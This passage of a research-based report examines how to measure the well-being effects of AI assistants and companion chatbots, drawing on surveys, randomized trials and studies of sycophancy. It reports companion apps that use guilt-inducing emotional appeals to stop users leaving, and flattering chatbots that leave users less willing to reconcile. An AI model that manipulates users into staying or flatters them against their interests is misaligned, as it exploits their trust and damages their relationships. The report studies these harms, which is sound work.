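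Each answer is a report of instant utility. Because the signals come at random times, an activity that fills a fifth of a person's waking hours gets about a fifth of the signals, so a plain average of the answers estimates how the whole period felt. Multiplying this average by the length of the period estimates total utility, if the middle of the line means neutral and equal distances along it mean equal differences in feeling.

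The method rarely samples short events. With three signals in a 16-hour day, the chance that one arrives during a given five-minute chat is about 1.6%. A developer studying chats would have to ask the question when a chat ends and again some hours later.

The *day reconstruction method* replaces the signals with a structured diary. Respondents first divide the previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film, which usually last between 15 minutes and two hours (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004, *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)*). They name each episode and write down when it began and ended, what happened and how they felt. They don't hand in these notes, so they can write frankly.

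Participants open a second envelope, which contains the questions, only after they have written down their episodes, because knowing the questions could affect which episodes they include. For each episode, they state what they were doing, where and with whom, and rate twelve feelings from 0 to 6, including "happy", "worried/anxious" and "impatient for it to end". The full set of forms takes 45 to 75 minutes.

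Researchers can weight each episode by its length. If a user rates her happiness at 5 for half an hour with an assistant and at 1 for the next hour and a half, the plain average is 3 but the weighted average is 2. The result approximates total utility, although it relies on day-old memories. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), by the same researchers, found that the reports of 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. This is good evidence about how groups of people spend and experience their days, but weaker evidence that any one person reconstructs her day accurately.

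| What the person is asked | When | What the answer approximates |
|---|---|---|
| How she feels right now | At random moments | Instant utility, or total utility when averaged and multiplied by time |
| How she felt during each episode of yesterday | The next day | Total utility, rebuilt from memory |
| Whether a chat was worth her time | Days or weeks later | Remembered utility, including any consequences she knows of |
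| How satisfied she is with her life | At any time | Life evaluation, which is none of the four utilities |

### Income, mood and the choice of scale

A long dispute about money shows how far life evaluation and mood can diverge, and how easily a scale can mislead researchers about either. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). They reported their mood by answering yes or no to questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt enjoyment, worry or sadness. Ladder scores rose with the logarithm of income across the whole range, but mood improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year.

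The two measures were also related differently to other circumstances. In the table, a value of 1 is the difference associated with a roughly fourfold increase in income.

| Circumstance | Positive feelings yesterday | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Weekend | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| No time with friends or family yesterday | −7.13 | −0.75 |

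Headaches and solitude may look especially important for mood because respondents reported them for the same day as their feelings. People were probably in better spirits when Gallup interviewed them on weekends, yet they rated their lives no higher, which suggests that a passing mood has little effect on life evaluations.

Killingsworth's phone reports contradicted the $75,000 limit. Average mood rose with log income at almost exactly the same rate below $80,000 as above it. He suspected that the yes-or-no questions in earlier studies had hidden the gains at higher incomes. In those studies, even among people with the lowest incomes, more than 70% of responses were at the highest possible level of positive feeling. On his continuous scale, only 5.5% of answers were at the top.

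The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that mood did level off at about $100,000 for the least happy 15 to 20% of people. For most others it kept rising, and for the happiest group it rose faster above that income than below. The Gallup questions could separate the unhappy from everyone else but not distinguish degrees of happiness. The researchers compare them to a dementia test that can't rank healthy people's memories because almost all of them pass. Killingsworth had missed the levelling-off because he looked only at averages.

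The choice of scale also matters in comparisons between countries. *Economic development and emotional well-being* used graded questions about mood in 33 European countries and found that mood improves with national income. It suggests that cruder measures may explain some of the weaker results in earlier research.

A developer who asks users a yes-or-no question about whether they were satisfied could make the same mistake. If 90% say yes, the survey can show whether a new version helps the other 10%, but not whether it improves things for the 90%. A graded question avoids this, though the average could still rise while the least satisfied users gain nothing.

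Life evaluation is also too broad a measure to detect most of an assistant's effects. Killingsworth and colleagues point out that typical mood differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. If one kind of reply improved users' life satisfaction by a hundredth of a standard deviation, a developer would need about 157,000 survey answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A question about the chat itself needs far fewer answers, because the chat affects them much more.

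### What people say they want from a feed

Social media companies encountered the gap between use and satisfaction before makers of AI assistants did. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this gap among 806 American Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person first, and the researchers also obtained the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the posts in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

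Participants valued the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking showed them only slightly more than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. They valued the political posts it showed them 0.18 standard deviations less than the newest political posts, and those it showed were much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than without it. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred the ranking.

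When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by what each participant said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side hardly fell. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found less cause for concern among young adults, whose own choices of news exposed them to opposing views about as much as an engagement-based feed did. Their preferred order differed from the engagement-based order more than a random order did.

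Participants in the Twitter study answered in the same session, so their answers reflect a considered opinion but no later consequences. Milli and colleagues contrast their results with experiments on Facebook and Instagram, in which other researchers changed the ranking and surveyed people two weeks to three months later. Those surveys found no significant effect on how users felt about the other political side in general, although individual posts on Twitter had immediately made people feel worse about it. The immediate effect may fade, or a general question may be too broad to detect it.

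According to Milli and colleagues, platforms rarely observe what users say they want, whether through surveys or controls, so they still rank content mainly by engagement. A company with only a few survey answers can train a model on them to predict how other users would respond. This model works like a reward model and has the same weakness if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

### Surveys of chatbot users

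Most surveys of chatbot users ask about chatbots and about the users' lives in the same questionnaire. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

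Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. They measured well-being with six questions about life evaluation, mood, loneliness and support from others. About 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. These participants had lower well-being than other users with the same overall intensity of use, and the difference was about as large as that between single people and people in relationships.

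The link was stronger among companionship users who used chatbots more intensively or told them more about themselves. This pattern was clear only when the researchers classified users by their stated main reason for using chatbots. It was not significant when they classified users by their descriptions of the relationship or, for intensity, by their chat histories. Across all participants, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being.

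These results don't establish that companionship harms users or that other uses benefit them, because the groups may have differed from the start. Suppose a chatbot makes every user less lonely by one point on a ten-point scale, and only lonely people use it. Their loneliness falls from 8 to 7, while everyone else's stays at 4. In a later survey, users will be three points lonelier than non-users, even though the chatbot helped all of them.

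The chatbot could also be causing the loneliness, if people turn to it instead of their friends. Something else, such as a move to a new city, could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Zhang and colleagues discuss the first two possibilities and conclude that their data cannot establish cause. Gallup's researchers give the same warning. The warning also applies to the positive findings, since people who already feel well may have more energy for chatbots.

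Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to establish the order of events. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, published on an app company's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted more loneliness and loneliness predicted more chatbot use. But something else, such as a divorce halfway through the year, could still increase both, and only random assignment rules out such explanations.

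Users' own accounts don't settle the question either. Many of Zhang and colleagues' participants wrote that chatbots had given them emotional support or eased their loneliness, though some described becoming dependent and withdrawing from other people. A user can be right that a chat helped her one evening even if a year of use leaves her lonelier. In the Gallup study, young people who scrolled through online content to cope with loneliness rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person. Yet loneliness was less common among those with strong in-person friendships, and the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference.

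To train an assistant to improve its users' later well-being, a developer would have to randomly assign different replies to two groups of users and compare their later survey answers. Rewarding the assistant directly for users' later well-being would be a mistake, because it would receive less reward for talking to lonely people than to contented ones, whatever it said to them.

### Who answers, what they remember and what they compare it with

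People who answer a later survey may differ from those who don't. Zhang and colleagues found 1,417 eligible people, and 80% of them completed the survey. Only 237 of these also donated chat histories, although donors were paid a further $20, and they chose which conversations to share. The researchers adjusted statistically for who donated, but they could not recover conversations that people had held back.

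The survey also covered only active users who had been on the service for more than a month. If some people leave a companion chatbot because they have made friends, a survey of those who remain will miss these successes, along with anyone who left because the chatbot made them feel worse.

A survey that appears inside an app has a similar bias. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users are still active after a month and 80% of them are satisfied, but only 30% of the 400 who left are. The survey will show 80% satisfaction, although the figure for all 1,000 users is 60%. It measures remembered utility only among users whose decision utility was high enough for them to return. Contacting former users by email would reduce the bias, though many wouldn't reply.

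Memory introduces errors within a single day. In *Real-time Symptom Assessment in Patients With Endometriosis*, 19 patients rated their abdominal pain during the day and again in the evening. Their real-time ratings averaged 3.3, and their daily maximums averaged 4.8. In the evening they rated the day at 4.3, closer to the average maximum than to the real-time average. Another nine patients did not complete or return the evening questionnaire. *Results From a Psychometric Validation Study* found the same tendency in people with irritable bowel syndrome. This tendency fits the laboratory evidence that intense moments dominate memory.

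In the bowel study, evening ratings of most symptoms still correlated strongly with the daily averages (above 0.8), so later ratings can be too high or too low and still rank people in roughly the right order. A comparison between two assistants will also hold if memory distorts both sets of ratings equally, but it may not if one assistant produces more striking moments.

A person's standards can also change between surveys. A user might rate an assistant 8 in her first week because it can write a program at all, and 6 a year later because she now expects the program to work the first time, even if the assistant has improved. The ladder question has the same problem, because each respondent decides what the best possible life would be. A user who learns of new possibilities may place her life a rung lower even though nothing in it has got worse.

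People also differ in their standards. Almost half of the young Australians with AI companions in the Gallup study rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. The Australians may have had better companions, or the Poles may expect more of a friend. Gallup's researchers also caution against comparing these ratings with ratings of human friendships, since people may judge the two differently. Answers to questions about events, such as whether the program ran or the two friends are speaking again, depend less on people's standards.

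In *Position* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that developers should measure delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. They add that platforms rarely observe such outcomes, which are also hard to turn into a training signal.

Later surveys are hard to learn from partly because one score covers many replies. A user who has 60 chats in a month, with five replies in each, receives 300 replies. If she then rates the assistant 6 out of 10, the developer can't tell which replies raised the score and which lowered it. Showing her the transcript of one randomly chosen chat and asking about that narrows the score to five replies and relies less on her memory. But the developer then needs many more users to answer, and has to wait long enough for the advice to have had an effect.

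## Long trials of companion chatbots, and the split between wanting and liking

Surveys of existing users can't establish what companion chatbots do to people, so several groups of researchers have randomly assigned people to chatbots, in some cases for weeks. In the largest of these trials, people slowly lost interest in an unusually friendly chatbot, yet felt sadder about having to stop talking to it. The researchers interpret this using a theory of drug addiction, in which people can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

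### Rats, milkshakes and weak cocaine

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds. A rat can't rate its instant utility, so researchers look for signs of it in the rat's face. Like a human baby, a rat licks its lips at a sweet taste and gapes at a bitter one. Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that deal with reward. The rats stopped eating, drinking and pursuing any other reward, but they still licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats worked harder for food but showed no more pleasure in eating it.

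Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, and that *liking*, the pleasure of getting it, depends on something else. Evidence from Parkinson's patients, who have too little dopamine, supports this. They give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about them.

In another experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too weak to produce any feeling or any detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. The weak dose therefore had decision utility for them, although they detected no pleasure from it.

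According to the 1993 theory, repeated, spaced doses of a drug make some people's dopamine systems more reactive, and the change can last for years. A cue such as a familiar place then sets off a burst of wanting, even if the drug pleases them no more than it used to. Cues also explain why flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over. Many people never reach this stage, and 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted.

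On a rival account, people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but point out that people also relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Others explain addiction as habit, but Robinson and Berridge argue that habit alone can't solve the new problems a person faces in finding money and a seller every day.

Researchers have extended the theory beyond drugs. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorko*, for example, uses it to discuss gambling. The theory is harder to apply to conversation, because drugs act on the dopamine system far more directly than a chat does, and none of the chatbot trials measured dopamine or people's reactions to cues. Researchers can still use it to look for people in those trials who seek a chatbot more while enjoying it no more, or even less. Since wanting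 can be unconscious, they also have reason to observe what people do as well as ask them.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this pattern among 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. They asked each participant to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

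The chatbot was Llama 3.1, a model whose internal workings outsiders can alter. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that makes replies more relationship-seeking when added to the model's own lists and less so when subtracted. They used five strengths, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. At +1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in getting closer to the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. In tests, the vector kept the chatbot's manner stable when a user asked it to behave differently, while written instructions often failed to do so.

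The study also randomized whether people discussed emotional and personal topics or debated British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

The main comparison is between the two warm versions (+0.5 and +1) and the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

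| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first chat (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth chat | +4 |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2, within chance |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
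| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations, within chance |

The gap in how engaging people found the warm and cold versions narrowed over the month. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points out of 100 over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to a chatbot that had put them off at first.

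A developer who compared the two kinds of chatbot after one conversation would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. But the warm versions still led after twenty conversations, so asking the same question a month later would weaken but not remove the incentive to build them.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth level of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, not far below the peak.

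Warm versions also lifted mood more during a conversation, by 2.5 points, though the effect faded over the month. Neither emotional health nor social health depended on how warm the chatbot was. Emotional health combined scales for depression, anxiety and general well-being, and social health combined loneliness with social connections. The margin of error on emotional health was 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but very small average effects of warmth over a month.

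The topic of conversation had a slightly larger effect. After a month, people who had talked about emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also relied more on the chatbot and had a stronger wish for future AI companionship.

At the end, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their chatbot and finishing at once. Saying goodbye took extra, unpaid time, but 44% did it, and they had reported much more sadness about the chats ending than the rest (66 against 36). This is good evidence that the sadness ratings were meaningful. But goodbyes were also common with the coldest version, and goodbye rates didn't differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions.

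### What one extra person in 23 means

Kirk and colleagues also drew two trend lines for each participant, one for liking, based on ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and one for wanting, based on weekly ratings of sadness.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell fit the pattern that the researchers call dependency formation, but some people would fit it by chance. Liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two trends were independent, about 28% would show both (0.41 × 0.68). The actual share was lower, which means that wanting and liking tended to move together. The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so it would include someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while her sadness rose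 from 40 to 41.

The comparison between versions is therefore better evidence than the 23% itself. To express it, the researchers used the *number needed to harm*, a measure from medicine of how many people must face a risk for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

Their results imply that about 25% of people with a warm version fitted the pattern, against about 21% of those with a cold one. The difference is just over 4 percentage points, so the number needed to harm is 23. The share was about 27% among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and about 18% among people who debated policy with a cold one, which gives a number needed to harm of 11.

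People counted as harmed if they fit a statistical profile. Nobody diagnosed them with an addiction, and their health didn't have to get worse. The evidence for the figure of 23 is also thin, because the researchers tested only for an increase in risk (p = 0.025). A test for a difference in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.05, right at the usual threshold. The evidence for the figure of 11 is stronger (p = 0.002).

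### Other readings of the sadness and the boredom

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The conversations resumed on Monday after each of the first three Fridays, but ended for good on the fourth. Sadness rose among users of every version of the chatbot, mainly in that final week. This looks more like a reaction to an approaching loss than a craving that had built up over a month. Sadness rose slightly faster with warmer versions, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

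Sadness is also a doubtful measure of wanting, because people can be sad to lose something they enjoy in moderation, such as a holiday. Robinson and Berridge distinguish wanting from the distress of going without. The Friday question is about distress, so it fits the withdrawal account of addiction at least as well as Robinson and Berridge's. The wish for future AI companionship is closer to wanting, but it is only a stated intention. Attendance couldn't show whether anybody felt drawn back, because the researchers paid people to turn up each day.

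The measure of liking has a similar weakness. A rat shows pleasure while it tastes the sugar, but participants rated the chatbot a minute or so after each conversation. Their ratings are therefore closer to remembered utility than to experienced utility. They may also have rated the twentieth chat against higher expectations than the first.

Even a real fall in liking could be harmless, since novelty also wears off in friendships. Kirk and colleagues accept this but argue that in a healthy friendship something better replaces the novelty. In their trial, the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. This is their best evidence that the relationships weren't deepening. The setting limits this evidence, because few friendships would deepen on ten minutes each weekday, with a topic picked from a list of 25.

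The steering vector affected sycophancy as well as warmth. The chatbot's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% in a test over a slightly wider range of strengths (−1.5 to +1.5). People may have liked the warm versions partly because the chatbot agreed with them, and perhaps tired of those versions partly for the same reason.

The trial's broadest claim, that a month of AI use brought no benefit to health, has the least support. Everyone in the four-week trial had a chatbot, so its randomized comparisons can show the effects of warmth or an emotional topic, but not of chatting itself. To estimate that effect, the researchers used a comparison group who had a single session, recruited from the same pool but not assigned at random. People who debated policy for a month ended up in somewhat better emotional health than this group, and people who discussed emotional matters ended up about the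 same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have done no direct damage, but may have kept people from a benefit they could have had from another topic. Their finding that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session needs the same caution, because it also relies on the nonrandom comparison.

### Trials that compare chatbots with something else

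In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked some participants to talk to Replika, a popular companion app, for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, and a control group without a chatbot to play word games such as Wordle. Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or larger, about ten times the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

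The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but not after three. The chatbot may have created a wish for company or left an existing one unsatisfied.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, but their scores on the social health scale were no different from other users'. A developer who asked users whether a chatbot had helped their social lives would have received favorable answers mainly from the people most inclined to treat it as a person.

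Guingrich and Graziano also measured something close to wanting. Four weeks after the trial, when people were no longer paid for daily use, they asked them whether they had continued. In the chatbot group, 22% had, compared with 62% of those who had played word games. So three weeks with Replika didn't create a habit for most people, at least compared with some very popular games.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who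 chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four.

The apparent harm from longer use in that second finding may have another explanation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants decided how long to talk. A bad month could make a person both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano, summarizing an earlier version of the results, also point out that the links were small and that there was no group without a chatbot.

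UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 students in their first term at university. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student each day, another talked to a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, though people's mood was less negative after talking to it. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people also need to give support, which a chatbot doesn't let them do. The students who texted each other had also met briefly in person beforehand, which may explain some of their advantage.

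### Fifteen minutes of relief

The most favourable results come from shorter experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. In one study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people recruited online rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, and more than YouTube. The researchers excluded half of the 601 recruits, most of them for misreading a question about the order of the survey, but the results held when they put these people back in.

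Before the session, participants also predicted how lonely they would feel afterwards, and they underestimated the relief. The usual worry about addictive products is the reverse, that people expect to enjoy them more than they do. The underestimate may occur only among beginners, since none of the 42 people the researchers asked beforehand mentioned an AI companion among the technologies they used to cope with loneliness.

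In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each daily session, but the benefit didn't build up from one day to the next. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), describes an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional appeals when users tried to leave. One chatbot replied "I exist solely for you, remember?", and another described itself grabbing the user's wrist. In an experiment with members of the general public, such appeals made people stay significantly longer.

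De Freitas argues that these appeals draw on a different motive from the usual wish for comfort from a companion. If the chatbot appears to be suffering, the user feels responsible for it. She may then stay without enjoying or craving the extra minutes, as a guest stays at a dull party to avoid hurting the host.

### Comparison, dose and population

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared chatbots with different things.

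| Study | Time with the chatbot | Compared with | Loneliness or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One 15-minute session | YouTube or a human stranger | Better than YouTube, about equal to the stranger |
| A wellness chatbot for students, described by De Freitas | Six weeks | No chatbot | Better |
| UBC | Daily for two weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Worse than the student, equal to the journal |
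| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for three weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5–10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | Colder versions of the chatbot | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day for four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No clear difference |

Chatbots did well compared with no intervention, about as well as other small daily activities, and worse than a fellow student over two weeks. The comparison with no intervention overstates their benefit the most, because people given an app also get attention and a reason to expect improvement.

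The studies also measured loneliness over different periods. De Freitas and his colleagues asked how lonely people felt at that moment, while the longer trials used questionnaires about how people generally feel. Suppose a chatbot makes someone 10 points less lonely for half an hour a day and has no other effect. Their average loneliness over 16 waking hours falls by 0.3 points. A monthly questionnaire would almost certainly miss this, even though they felt less lonely each time they used the chatbot.

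Participants spent little time with the chatbots. Those in the Replika trial had to use it for only three and a half hours in total, and Kirk and colleagues' participants spent between about two and three hours. Some regular Replika users talk to it for hours a day, so finding no average effect after three hours is weak evidence about whether the chatbot harms or helps them.

Researchers also chose the chatbot for the participants, whereas regular users choose their own. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, users' posts expressed more sadness and loss than ChatGPT users' posts did after the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A trial that assigns a chatbot to a cross-section of the public will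 include few people who, like these Replika users, chose a companion and kept using it, so its average result is weak evidence of what happens to them.

### Heavy use and compulsive use

The time people spend with a chatbot is a poor guide to whether their use is compulsive. On Cleverbot, an older chatbot, conversations in which the user mentioned being lonely lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the others. Those users may have stayed longer because talking comforted them, or they may have kept going when they would rather have stopped.

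Researchers who study behavioural addictions look for other signs. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three that apply to companion chatbots: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, she needs more of it to get the same effect, and she feels bad when she has to stop. But love can look like this too. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about but less than a pet, and few people would call attachment to a pet a compulsion.

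Robinson and Berridge use "compulsion" more narrowly, to mean intense urges to continue despite serious consequences, often in someone who sincerely wants to quit. Two people might each talk to a companion for three hours a day. One sets the evening aside for it, enjoys most of it, and cuts down without much trouble when a friend comes to stay. The other means to stop after ten minutes, rarely does, cancels on the friend, and says the conversations have become dull. Their logs could be identical, but the second person's use is probably compulsive and the first's probably isn't, even if the first would be more upset to lose the app.

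To tell wanting from liking, a developer would need to know how much each user had planned to use the chatbot, how the conversations felt at the time, and what happened when the user tried to cut down. The developer could let users set a limit in the morning and see who tries to get round it at night. This test also picks up present bias. The developer could also stop the chatbot from appealing to a random half of users to stay when they say goodbye. If those users left sooner and were just as satisfied, the appeals had been keeping them there against their wishes.

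It is also necessary to ask people whether they endorse their own use, but that use can change their answer. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who spent a month with a warm version of the chatbot wanted more AI companionship afterward than those who spent a month with a cold version. A single session with the warm version had no clear effect on that wish a month later. If someone says after a year that three hours a day suits her, she may be right, or the chatbot may have changed her idea of a good evening. Her answer would be easier to interpret if someone had also asked her before the first conversation.

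## Trials that measure task and life outcomes

A developer who doubts what users report about themselves can look at objective outcomes instead, such as an exam mark or the time a job took. These are easiest to find when a task has a right answer or a clear end. Personal advice often has neither, so even the best trials of it rely mostly on what people report.

### Flattering advice about real conflicts

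The logs of rated conversations with Claude could not show how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) assigned replies at random to address this problem in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict, such as one in which they had excluded somebody, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

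Both chatbots were versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier paper with the same title that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and unacceptable. Participants then answered questions on scales that ran up to 7.

| Measure | Flattering chatbot minus critical chatbot |
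|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.45 |

People preferred the flattering version of the chatbot, although it left them less willing to reconcile. A developer would have chosen that version whether they judged by quality ratings, trust or intended return visits.

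In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma in which readers of an online forum had judged the person facing it to be in the wrong. Each participant read a single reply, either flattering or critical, and flattery had larger effects than in the live chats. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than rating one's willingness to apologise, but participants were writing to an imaginary person.

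In one of these experiments, participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly, but it influenced them no more than a reply labelled as AI did. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result among 2,800 people who discussed a dispute with a flattering chatbot. Warnings about sycophancy changed how they saw the chatbot but not its effect on them, so a user can distrust a flattering chatbot and still come away more certain that she was right.

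Flattery may not have caused all of the difference in willingness to repair. The comparison chatbot disapproved of everyone, so it may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been if left alone. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. No one outside the live conversations judged who was at fault, either. Some participants may have owed no apology, and a chatbot that pushed them towards one would have served them badly.

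In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of the November 2024 GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, often about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

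Participants found the flattering conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more ready to act on the advice. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in emotional well-being. The researchers had registered the satisfaction measure in advance only as exploratory, so the finding needs another trial to confirm it.

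A separate experiment with 1,099 people tested more directly how flattery affects people's views of a conflict. After one conversation about a conflict, those who used the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no less able to see that person's side. The measures differ from those of Cheng and colleagues, but the result makes it more likely that disapproval explains part of the earlier difference. None of these experiments recorded whether the friend, partner or relative thought the relationship had recovered.

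### Advice and well-being two to three weeks later

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 adults, a representative sample of the British population, talk to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers waited two to three weeks before asking what had happened, so that participants had time to act. About 95% answered this second set of questions.

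Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, since the chatbot had made suggestions to them too. This high figure suggests that people interpreted "following advice" broadly, and nobody checked what they had done. Even so, reported compliance stayed above 60% when an AI classifier judged the advice to be high-stakes. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

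The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 units lower than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.07 to +0.04. Any lasting advantage of advice over a chat about hobbies was therefore very small on average. A developer who measured mood at the end of the chat would have steered people away from their problems because of a difference that had nearly disappeared by the follow-up.

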